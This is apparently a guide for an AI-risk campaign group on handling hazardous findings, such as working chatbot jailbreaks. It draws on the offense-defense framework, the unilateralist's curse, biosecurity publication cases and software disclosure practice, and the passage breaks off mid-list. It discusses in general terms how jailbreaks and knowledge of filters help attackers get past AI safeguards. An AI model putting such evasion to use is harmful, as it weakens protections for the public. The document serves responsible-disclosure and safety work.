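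The message also survived by luck. Nobody can count the militants who heard the same warnings and did nothing, or the attacks that never happened because a warning persuaded a government to prepare. One memo can show that attention hazards are real, but it can't show how often warnings inspire attackers or whether al-Qaeda would have started its programme anyway, let alone that the warnings did more harm than good.

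The case should still trouble campaigners, because the claim that the danger existed was what drew Zawahiri's attention. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the source may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. He gave no method, so a policy that withheld every hazardous detail but allowed every claim would have allowed the broadcast.

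The Western warnings that Zawahiri described had also wrongly made the weapons sound easy to produce. Aum Shinrikyo, with far more money than al-Qaeda's programme, tried to spread anthrax in 1993, but the strain it used was harmless. The exaggeration arguably even did some good by sending al-Qaeda off on a cheap and hopeless project, but it would be reckless to count on that again. Zawahiri told Atef that finding a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", and al-Qaeda never found an adequate one. A current AI model could supply part of what he wanted from that specialist. Campaigners who say that AI will soon let anybody build a weapon are repeating the part of the old warnings that attracted him, so they should at least be sure it's true first.

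### When the danger is already in the newspapers

Bostrom thinks discussing a fact can do further harm even if the fact is already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to hurt people for one that works, and anyone who points to the most promising ones shortens that search.

The argument about attention hazards applies only when a warning points attackers to something they might have missed, and by late 2026 the broadest warnings about AI no longer do. Newspapers report that models can hack networks, and government agencies publish the results themselves. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that already jailbreak commercial chatbots to plan attacks. A PauseAI leaflet saying that AI could help terrorists would give such groups no new information, but it might reach a voter or legislator who hadn't thought about the danger. Attention hazards are therefore a weak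 objection to the general campaign. The objection is stronger when hardly anyone has heard of a danger, as when scientists decided to warn the public about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

A specific warning can shorten an attacker's search even when the general danger is well known. It might identify one pathogen as especially promising, or one type of building as badly protected. The facts needn't be secret. A volunteer who reads twenty published papers and ranks the weaknesses they describe has produced a ranking that none of the papers contained, and a better ranking is more useful to an attacker. Bostrom makes the same point about defenders who concentrate on their own greatest vulnerabilities.

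Naming a chatbot that gives weapons advice falls somewhere in between. It puts pressure on the developer, but it also lets a would-be attacker know which chatbot to try. A group could reduce this risk by waiting until the developer has had a chance to fix the problem, and by not saying which weapon the advice was about.

Public agencies already draw distinctions like these. AISI publishes how well models perform in its tests but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The National Cyber Security Centre named the hacking software it was seeing most often, presumably because attackers were already using it and defenders needed to recognise it. A volunteer drafting a press release could check whether each sentence tells an attacker where to look next. They could then say that AI can help people break into computers but leave out a list of the hospitals with the oldest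 software.

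## How can a group weigh help to attackers against help to defenders?

The list of hospitals with the oldest software is an easy case, because a group could warn the hospitals privately. Many findings are harder to judge because the same facts would help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide which side gains more.

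Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument about GPT-2, an early text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately share the larger versions, for fear of misuse, and called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from software security, and critics drew on the same field to argue that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that publishing often favours defenders in software, but warned that AI researchers couldn't assume the same of their own work. Their factors for weighing help to attackers against help to defenders can be applied to a whole field or to a single publication, so a campaign group could use them for one finding.

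### Would people have found out anyway?

The first factor is counterfactual possession, which means whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Posting a jailbreak gives little to attackers who have already discovered it or learned it from each other, and a warning adds little if the developer already knows about it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Even if foreign intelligence services already have a jailbreak, for example, posting it could help less capable attackers who don't.

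Defenders might gain an insight that helps them build a fix, or they might only learn that a problem exists. Alerting them is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, but valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses. A security team therefore learns nothing from a leaflet about AI-assisted hacking, while a developer may learn a great deal from a report of a particular jailbreak.

Volunteers may also argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, thirty groups could each post a dangerous prompt because they think another group might post it anyway.

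They also exclude the argument that most of the material has already been published. This seems too strict for a small group. If a newspaper has printed a jailbreak in full and the developer has blocked it, refusing to quote it protects almost nobody. A group could reasonably consider what others have already published, but not what they might publish next.

### Who could use it, and who could fix it?

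Knowledge helps attackers only if they find it, understand it and have any money, equipment or other knowledge they need to apply it. They need almost nothing else to use a prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. For example, a volunteer who explains how a chatbot's filter recognises weapons questions helps people write questions that get past it.

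Defenders need the same ability to understand a finding, but the benefit of telling them depends on three further factors:

- **Resources for finding a fix.** How many more people or organisations would work on the problem once they knew about it?
- **Whether a fix exists.** A small change may remove one weakness, while another is fundamental to the system. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, for example, so publishing how to make a virus like that would do little for defenders.
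- **The cost of spreading the fix.** A company can change its own website at once, but some fixes require millions of people to act.

Shevlane and Dafoe use a discovery about locks to show how hard it can be to spread a fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to an office or apartment building could work out the master key. He said there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. In his own field, a patch can often reach every user over the internet.

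A jailbreak for a company's own chatbot is more like a software flaw, because the company can block it centrally. If the same prompt works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, nobody can fix every copy. Other kinds of AI misuse exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Partly for this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

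### The middle band, and how AI changes it

A publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The range of people a publication helps depends on the knowledge in it. If only a handful of the best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps nearly everyone with the skill to apply it. If the publication includes ready-made attack code, it also helps people with very little skill. Different parts of the same finding can also help different people. An explanation of why a jailbreak works would help a skilled person adapt it to other models, while the prompt itself would help a beginner. A group that removes the prompt but leaves the explanation therefore withholds help only from the beginner.

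AI models may lower the bottom edge of the band by supplying skills that readers lack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this for AISI, in which half of the 157 participants had AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started or motivated them to keep going. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The trial ended in January 2026, before the large advances of that spring.

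In biology, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 cope much better with badly written questions than models from mid-2025 did. This improvement matters most for beginners. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that inexperience was never a dependable barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. A trial by Hong and colleagues gives this some support. Of the novices who had only the internet, 55% grew human cells, many more than the researchers had expected, though very few completed the core tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reaches the more reassuring conclusion that neither model Beam's developer tested gives novices material help with biological weapons, but its trial was small and involved no laboratory work.

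AI could also lower the top edge of the band by discovering things that people once had to learn from publications. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports simulated attacks in which both models found their own route. A criminal with that ability needs a volunteer's post less. But those models ran without safeguards, so for people limited to the public versions, the top edge has probably moved less than the bottom one. That would widen the band and put more of a group's readers inside it. A working jailbreak might help readers both discover dangerous knowledge and apply it, which is a reason to treat it more strictly than a description of a single flaw.

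One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a well-chosen document can sometimes help a novice as much as an AI model can. For one of their eight task sets, they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices with AI averaged 0.534 and those without it averaged 0.582, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature. The result is uncertain because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to help, but it gives volunteers reason to doubt that pointing someone to the right published paper is harmless.

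### A worked comparison

Shevlane and Dafoe don't give a formula, but a simple inequality can illustrate how their factors combine. On security grounds alone, a group should publish a version of a finding only if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *n* × *a* × *h*

The left side is the help to defenders:

- *p* is the chance that publishing gets somebody to work on a fix who otherwise wouldn't have.
- *s* is the chance that a fix exists and reaches the people who need it.
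- *H* is the harm that the fix would prevent.

The right side is the help to attackers:

- *n* is the number of would-be attackers who see the post and wouldn't otherwise have had the knowledge.
- *a* is the share of them who can use what they read.
- *h* is the average harm that each of those people would do.

Suppose a volunteer finds a jailbreak for a popular chatbot. The numbers below are invented. In every version, *s* is 0.6, *H* is 100 units of harm, *n* is 50 and *h* is 2.

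| Version | *p* | *a* | Help to defenders | Help to attackers | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.20 | 0.02 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Redacted evidence | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Full detail | 0.55 | 0.80 | 33 | 80 | −47 |

The redacted version does best here because it persuades more people that the problem is real without giving most attackers what they need. Going from redacted evidence to full detail adds 3 units of help to defenders and 70 to attackers. A real group won't know these quantities accurately, but it can often tell that one more paragraph would help attackers much more than defenders. If the volunteer sent the full detail only to the developer, the group could keep most of the 33 units of help to defenders while giving attackers almost nothing.

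The ranking changes if readers have a capable AI model. Suppose the model can fill in what the group has removed, so that half of the would-be attackers can use the redacted version. The help to attackers then rises from 10 to 50, and the balance falls to −20. If the model also lets 5% of them use the bare claim, that version still has a balance of +7. Redaction that was good enough a few years ago may therefore fail now. Before relying on it, a group should check what a current model can reconstruct, without sending the hazardous detail to a service that might store it.

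Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. With a dangerous pathogen, *h* could be so large that the risk would outweigh all the benefits even if *a* were tiny, and nobody could estimate either number well. A group would then do better to withhold the detail than to rely on the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice with their study. They acknowledged that showing how much AI helps novices creates an attention hazard, but argued that concealing it would hinder the development of safeguards. They published combined results and left out instructions that could help someone misuse biology.

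### The benefits that the comparison leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only whether publishing increases or reduces misuse. They set aside other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, economic growth and more public control over research, and they say their framework should be only one input to a decision about publishing.

Many of the dangers PauseAI talks about have no quick technical fix, and a new law may take years. If *s* in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the claim alone would score −1, the redacted version −7.5 and the full detail about −77. A group that considered only these scores would have to stay silent about the dangers that most need public debate.

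A campaign also has to count what voters and legislators gain from knowing about a danger. If that were worth 10 units for the claim and 12 for either of the fuller versions, the balances would be +9 for the claim, +4.5 for the intermediate version and about −65 for the full detail. The claim would then be worth publishing, but the full detail still would not. The result depends on the invented numbers, but most of the public benefit plausibly comes from the claim, since few voters would learn anything from the wording of a prompt.

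However, campaigners are poorly placed to estimate this benefit, because they get the publicity while strangers bear most of the risk. One safeguard is to count only the public benefit that each extra detail adds, so that nobody can use the importance of the whole campaign to justify including a single prompt.

### When any of twenty people can post

Even a group that estimates these quantities without bias can publish too much if many members can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Everyone wants to do good, but the person who most overrates the benefit makes the decision for all of them.

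In their model, publishing has a true value that nobody knows exactly. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each person publishes if their own estimate is positive. Suppose a post would be harmful, and each member has a probability *e* of wrongly judging it safe. One member holds back with probability 1 − *e*. If *N* members judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them posts is therefore

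1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

With 20 members and an error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one member errs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If five people had seen the finding, it would be about 23%, and with a hundred it would be over 99%. An open channel is therefore a bad place to ask whether something is safe to post, and asking there may also publish it.

Now suppose that each member who wants to post needs the approval of one other member, who judges independently and has the same error rate. Both must be wrong for the harmful post to go out, so each member's chance of posting it falls from 5% to 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the 20 members posts it is then 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 5%. The rule works only if members can't choose their reviewers. If they can ask around until somebody agrees, the harmful post goes out whenever at least two of the 20 misjudge it, and the chance of that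 is about 26%.

### Vetoes and shared mistakes

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of 20 members has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless post dangerous, and any one of them can block it, about 64% of harmless posts, including legitimate warnings, would be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Requiring one independent reviewer to support each objection would again reduce the share of harmless posts blocked to about 5%.

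Bostrom and colleagues also consider majority voting, which does well in their calculations for five people. With the same 5% error rate, a panel of three that decides by majority would wrongly release about 0.7% of harmful posts and wrongly block about 0.7% of harmless ones. Only three people would need to read the material if whoever found it sent it straight to the panel.

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but members of a campaign group read the same forums and distrust the same companies. Suppose instead that one finding in ten is deceptive, so that each member has a 50% chance of misjudging it, and that nobody misjudges the other nine. The average error rate is still 5%, but the results are very different:

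| Rule | Mistake | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 20 can post | A harmful post appears | 64% | 10% |
| Each poster needs one reviewer | A harmful post appears | 5% | 10% |
| Any of 20 can veto | A harmless post is blocked | 64% | 10% |
| Each veto needs one supporter | A harmless post is blocked | 5% | 10% |
| A panel of three votes | Either | 0.7% | 5% |

Shared errors make both the reckless post and the needless veto less likely, because members tend to be wrong about the same few findings. They also make review much less useful. When a finding is deceptive, at least one of the 20 authors nearly always finds a reviewer who makes the same mistake. If everyone made exactly the same errors, every figure in the table would be 5% and a second opinion would not help. A group therefore gains more from one reviewer with a different background, such as a biologist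 outside the campaign, than from several members who think alike.

### Is the curse always bad?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They could discuss the decision first, though discussing dangerous information may spread it. They could require a larger apparent benefit before acting, and a still larger one if more people have the same finding. Or they could defer to a vote or an agreed rule. A volunteer who can't consult anyone can still ask whether most others in the same position would publish.

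This might have stopped some valuable disclosures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, although people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against the principle. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational people could, but doubt that real people can manage the calculation. A volunteer who has just found a frightening jailbreak and doesn't know who else has it seems especially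 unlikely to manage it.

The Ellsberg objection is much stronger for claims than for hazardous detail. The Pentagon Papers mattered because they showed what the government knew about the war, and the public could use that knowledge without being able to build anything. A jailbreak is more like the hydrogen bomb mechanism that staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published in 1979 to protest nuclear secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake. A group could let members publicly accuse a company or government without a colleague's permission, but require a second opinion before anyone releases a method.

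## What do the biosecurity publication debates show?

Biologists have sought second opinions on dangerous methods for years. Four cases since 2011 are especially useful to a campaign group because in each one someone withheld information, and later events give some idea of whether withholding it helped.

### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, two laboratories were trying to publish experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill people but rarely spreads between them. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had sent his to *Nature*. Both papers described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government,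 recommended that both papers leave out the details that would let someone recreate the viruses.

According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted to share the warning while limiting the risk of misuse. Before the H5N1 studies, scientists hadn't known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. Even the redacted papers would have shown a capable virologist that it could, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, but health officials needed the same information.

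The board reversed its position within months. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, experts discussed unpublished data and the two scientists clarified their results. Both then revised their papers. At the end of March the NSABB unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further corrections.

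The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, so the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work soon. Knowing the mutations might help officials spot dangerous strains in animals and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The majority also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful results. The six dissenters thought someone could misuse Fouchier's paper straight away, because his altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the natural strain. They doubted that knowing the mutations would help existing surveillance much, and feared that officials looking for these mutations would miss different ones that arose in nature.

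An unclear draft may have caused some of the original alarm. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the editor of *Science* wanted the final version to state plainly that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. A panel that questions the researchers behind a finding may learn that it is more or less dangerous than the write-up suggests.

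Redaction also had a practical flaw, because some scientists and health officials would have needed the missing details and no secure system existed for sharing them. Both sides of the NSABB vote agreed that the government needed such a system. Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* reports that many people read the export control rules as allowing full publication or none, and the Dutch government was considering whether such rules could block Fouchier's paper. After a delay of about six months, both journals published the papers in full. A third of the board still opposed full publication of one of them, so the outcome doesn't prove that publishing in full was safe.

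### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 scientists led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced a new form of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby and reported that no available antitoxin could neutralise it. They published without its genetic sequence, the kind of omission the NSABB had first recommended for the flu papers. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to publish sequences, but it made an exception and planned to add this one once an antitoxin existed.

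Scientific American reported that scientists were divided. David Relman, an NSABB member who had opposed full publication of the flu studies, thought the Californians had done the right thing. Fouchier thought they should have waited for an antitoxin and then published everything, because laboratories elsewhere could not use the redacted papers to recognise the new strain.

But other scientists couldn't check the claim. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that US officials had never advised withholding the sequence and had wanted a sample of the bacterium to test existing treatments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for one in 2011 and received it in January 2014, three months after the public announcement. Researchers in Germany and Wisconsin also asked for access but didn't get it. One of them wrote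 to the journal that, without the materials, nobody could properly judge whether the toxin was new. The editors replied that they had expected Arnon to share the materials with reputable scientists.

The toxin looked much less alarming once other laboratories had the strain. In June 2015, CIDRAP reported, researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin showed that an existing antitoxin blocked it completely in mice. The toxin was a hybrid of known types, and the lead researcher guessed that the Californians had tested a weaker, older antitoxin. Scientists at another US agency, who knew of the CDC's early results, had already published the sequence in December 2014, after it had been kept secret for 14 months following the announcement.

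Later tests therefore only partly justified the caution. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a scientific review, reports that existing antitoxins work much less efficiently on this toxin than on the standard toxins. But the claim that nothing available could neutralise it was wrong, and the team's secrecy delayed the tests that showed this.

Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, approved of publishing the warning without the sequence, but thought the team could have sent the sequence to qualified researchers in confidence. He proposed that in future a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or a sunset clause could force their eventual release. One of the journal's reviewers thought immediate release too risky and had similarly suggested that the team wait a year or two, then publish the whole paper.

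### Mirror bacteria

Arnon's team published its warning but withheld the details others needed to check it. The scientists who came to fear mirror bacteria kept their full argument private for nearly three years, then published it at great length.

Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. Scientists had warned against making such organisms as early as 1992, but few had examined the danger closely. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes how Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, began to investigate the danger with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. In February 2022 he took his worry to Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled too.

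Private discussions followed in small groups. Most of the scientists who signed the warning had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that one of them briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists in confidence a few weeks before the warning was published. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published it as an article in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report.

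The report explains why the scientists went public. They acknowledged that doing so would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that publicity is not always the best way to reduce a threat. They thought it necessary here for two reasons. First, well-meaning researchers would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Many biologists had long hoped to do so, and public funders in the United States, China and Europe had supported work in that direction. Second, the scientists wanted to put up barriers against misuse while mirror bacteria were still extremely hard to make. Making them would take many skilled people, years of work and a large budget, so the warning gave a malicious person little to use in the near future. It also gave honest scientists, funders and suppliers a reason not to help such a person by accident.

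In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the warning provided most of the fix, because scientists could prevent the danger by not building the organism. A private message might have stopped the few laboratories that received it, but it couldn't have reached researchers who had not yet chosen the project. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* makes the related argument that secrecy is unworkable when the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would create distrust between rival countries.

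Most of the activity since then has been among experts. By April 2025, Zadeh reports, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had backed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium and that two funders refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), no research group is known to be trying to create mirror life. The warning is probably one reason, but it can't be the only one, since some of the people who signed it had worked on mirror life and had already decided to stop.

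Governments have been slower to respond. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that they had still not set out any policy response by July 2026. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Some would forbid making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others regard it as a useful tool that is a long way from a living cell.

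Publication also let sceptics respond to the argument. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and doubts the value of raising the alarm so early. The scientists who issued the warning had asked colleagues to look for errors, and funders now support experiments on some of the disputed points. The botulinum claim could not be checked in this way until other laboratories had the strain.

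The report on mirror life still creates an attention hazard. The Harvard geneticist George Church has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could start from what scientists have already published, although most experts put mirror life one to three decades away. So far the wider public has barely noticed. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who attended the confidential briefing, was shocked that the news "didn't stop the world". The report had its effect through scientists and funders, so campaign groups should not assume that a frightening scientific report will win over voters.

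Mirror life is also an easier case than AI because researchers give up little by not making mirror bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the report, points out that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. AI developers would give up a great deal of money by pausing, so a warning alone is less likely to stop them.

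### Microsoft's Paraphrase project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing a case study for a workshop found that AI protein design tools could rework toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The researchers did this work on computers, and nobody made the redesigned toxins.

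According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company then followed a practice from software security and kept the finding under embargo, with those who knew of it agreeing to keep it private while they fixed the problem. For ten months, Microsoft worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the screening software. It announced the problem only after companies had widely adopted the repairs, and *Science* published the research in October 2025.

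Microsoft still had to decide how much of the method to release. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity experts it consulted wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. The company settled on tiered access, which means sorting material by hazard and giving each level only to people who have passed a check. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the restricted material. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that bars them from passing the material on. The terms also allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and cover what happens if IBBIS closes.

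This arrangement supplied the mechanism that the NSABB had asked for in 2012. The public learned that the flaw existed and that companies had worked on it, and qualified researchers could examine the evidence. The arrangement is expensive, though, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it indefinitely.

The repairs seem to have held up reasonably well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four repaired screening tools. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after updates. A separate laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that current design tools struggle to make proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. But Wittmann and colleagues warn that better design tools could defeat this kind of screening altogether. The team includes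 people from screening companies, DNA companies and IBBIS, so it was partly evaluating its own work. The team again left the most sensitive data with IBBIS.

### Tiers for a whole field

Microsoft designed its tiers for one project, whereas *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels for new data across virology. The aim is to keep the most dangerous data from developers who might train AI models on it. Two biological AI models did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data, which suggests that controlling data could limit what a model can do. Acting early matters because nobody can recall data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out.

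The proposal has five levels:

| Level | New data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Data showing general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Data on the spread and detection of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users must also prove who they are |
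| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approved projects only, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

In the secure systems, researchers send their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent board write clear rules, with guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. They draw on complaints about existing US committees for genetic data, which can take months to decide and sometimes give reasons that scientists find unclear.

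*Science* published a version of the proposal in February 2026. A month later, a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal raised one of the most practical objections to it. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asked how the plan would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, and companies were using early data to design vaccines before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. The plan allows exceptions during outbreaks, but a panel would have had to grant one before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

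The same academic's *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a related plan for biological AI tools and adds that universities promote people for releasing code and models openly. Researchers may get little credit for the extra work of controlling access. The main genetic databases have also long been open. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* explains that many scientists value free, anonymous access to them, and that this openness helps researchers in poorer countries. Even a simple identity check would end the anonymity.

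It is also unclear how much data the levels would need to cover. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If AI can work out dangerous properties from data that look harmless, the controls would have to cover much more data or they would stop working.

### What a volunteer group could borrow

Seeking advice early is the easiest practice for campaign groups to copy. Esvelt took his fear to someone who knew enough to prove him wrong, and a volunteer could do the same just as easily. Arnon consulted several government agencies, but they couldn't test his conclusion without the bacterium. Similarly, a group that asks an expert whether a chatbot's weapons advice is accurate will probably have to show the expert that advice.

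Campaign groups should plan how to handle dangerous material before anyone creates it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, uses the flu and botulinum cases to argue that existing biosecurity methods are poorly suited to controlling information. It recommends anticipating hazards before doing the work, considering how much a result would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in whatever way most favours the good ones. Before a volunteer starts testing a chatbot, then, a campaign group should decide who will receive the transcript.

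A group could also release a finding in stages, but the order matters. Microsoft's partners repaired the screening software before the public heard about the problem. In California, news of the toxin came out before the CDC could test it. A group that found a serious jailbreak would do better to tell the developer and an independent expert first, then publish the claim, and release the prompt much later, if at all. It should also set a date to review the decision, with the option of extending the secrecy for a biological method.

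The botulinum case also shows why someone other than the finder should keep the evidence. Arnon's laboratory controlled both the alarming claim and the material that could disprove it. A campaign group would be even more tempted to hold on to its evidence, because alarming claims bring it publicity. It could instead give a transcript to a university laboratory or a nonprofit and delete its own copy. A group with a budget like PauseAI's couldn't expect to reproduce IBBIS's whole system, and most volunteers couldn't expect access under such a system, because it is meant for scientists doing relevant research.

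Other parts of the biosecurity system transfer poorly to campaign groups. Scientists need journals for their careers, so an editor can insist on redaction and hold a paper for months while experts argue about it, but a volunteer can post to Discord in seconds. Funders can stop a line of research by refusing to pay for it, but a campaign group doesn't control anyone's research budget. The NSABB had 18 voting members, a classified briefing and the chance to question both authors, which no chat server moderator will have.

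Even professional editors find these decisions hard. Arturo Casadevall, who edited a microbiology journal and sat on the NSABB, told NPR in 2014 that journals were improvising and lacked the expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from similar experience that non-experts should not have to apply vague standards such as whether harm is "reasonably anticipated". A volunteer moderator would find it easier to follow a short list of banned content, such as working jailbreaks and laboratory instructions for dangerous pathogens, and to send anything doubtful to someone better qualified.

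## What does software vulnerability disclosure show, and where does the comparison fail?

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually report it to the company or group of programmers that maintains the software and can repair it. Security researchers call these maintainers the vendor, and have argued for more than thirty years about how long a finder should wait for the vendor before telling everyone else.

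### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s and early 1990s, people who found software flaws mostly reported them to the vendor or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated responses to security problems since 1988. The public heard little until a patch was ready, and some patches never came. Researchers tired of waiting turned to full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw immediately. Many did so on the Bugtraq mailing list.

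*Lessons learned* (Stewart and Cross, 2013) summarises the debate that followed. Supporters of full disclosure argued that it let administrators protect their systems immediately and stopped vendors from dismissing a flaw as hypothetical. Opponents replied that it also showed attackers what to do, and that anyone who found a flaw should warn the vendor privately and wait for an update.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise on Bugtraq. It would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Some critics still thought this was too slow. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also thought CERT/CC would be criticised whatever it did. CERT/CC's rule is an early example of coordinated disclosure, in which people who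 find a flaw first tell those who can fix it, then publish once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

### From report to publication

The procedure now has five stages:

1. Report. The finder sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, usually through an official security address. A finder who needs help can go to CERT/CC, which tries to verify the report. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* warns that it may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time.
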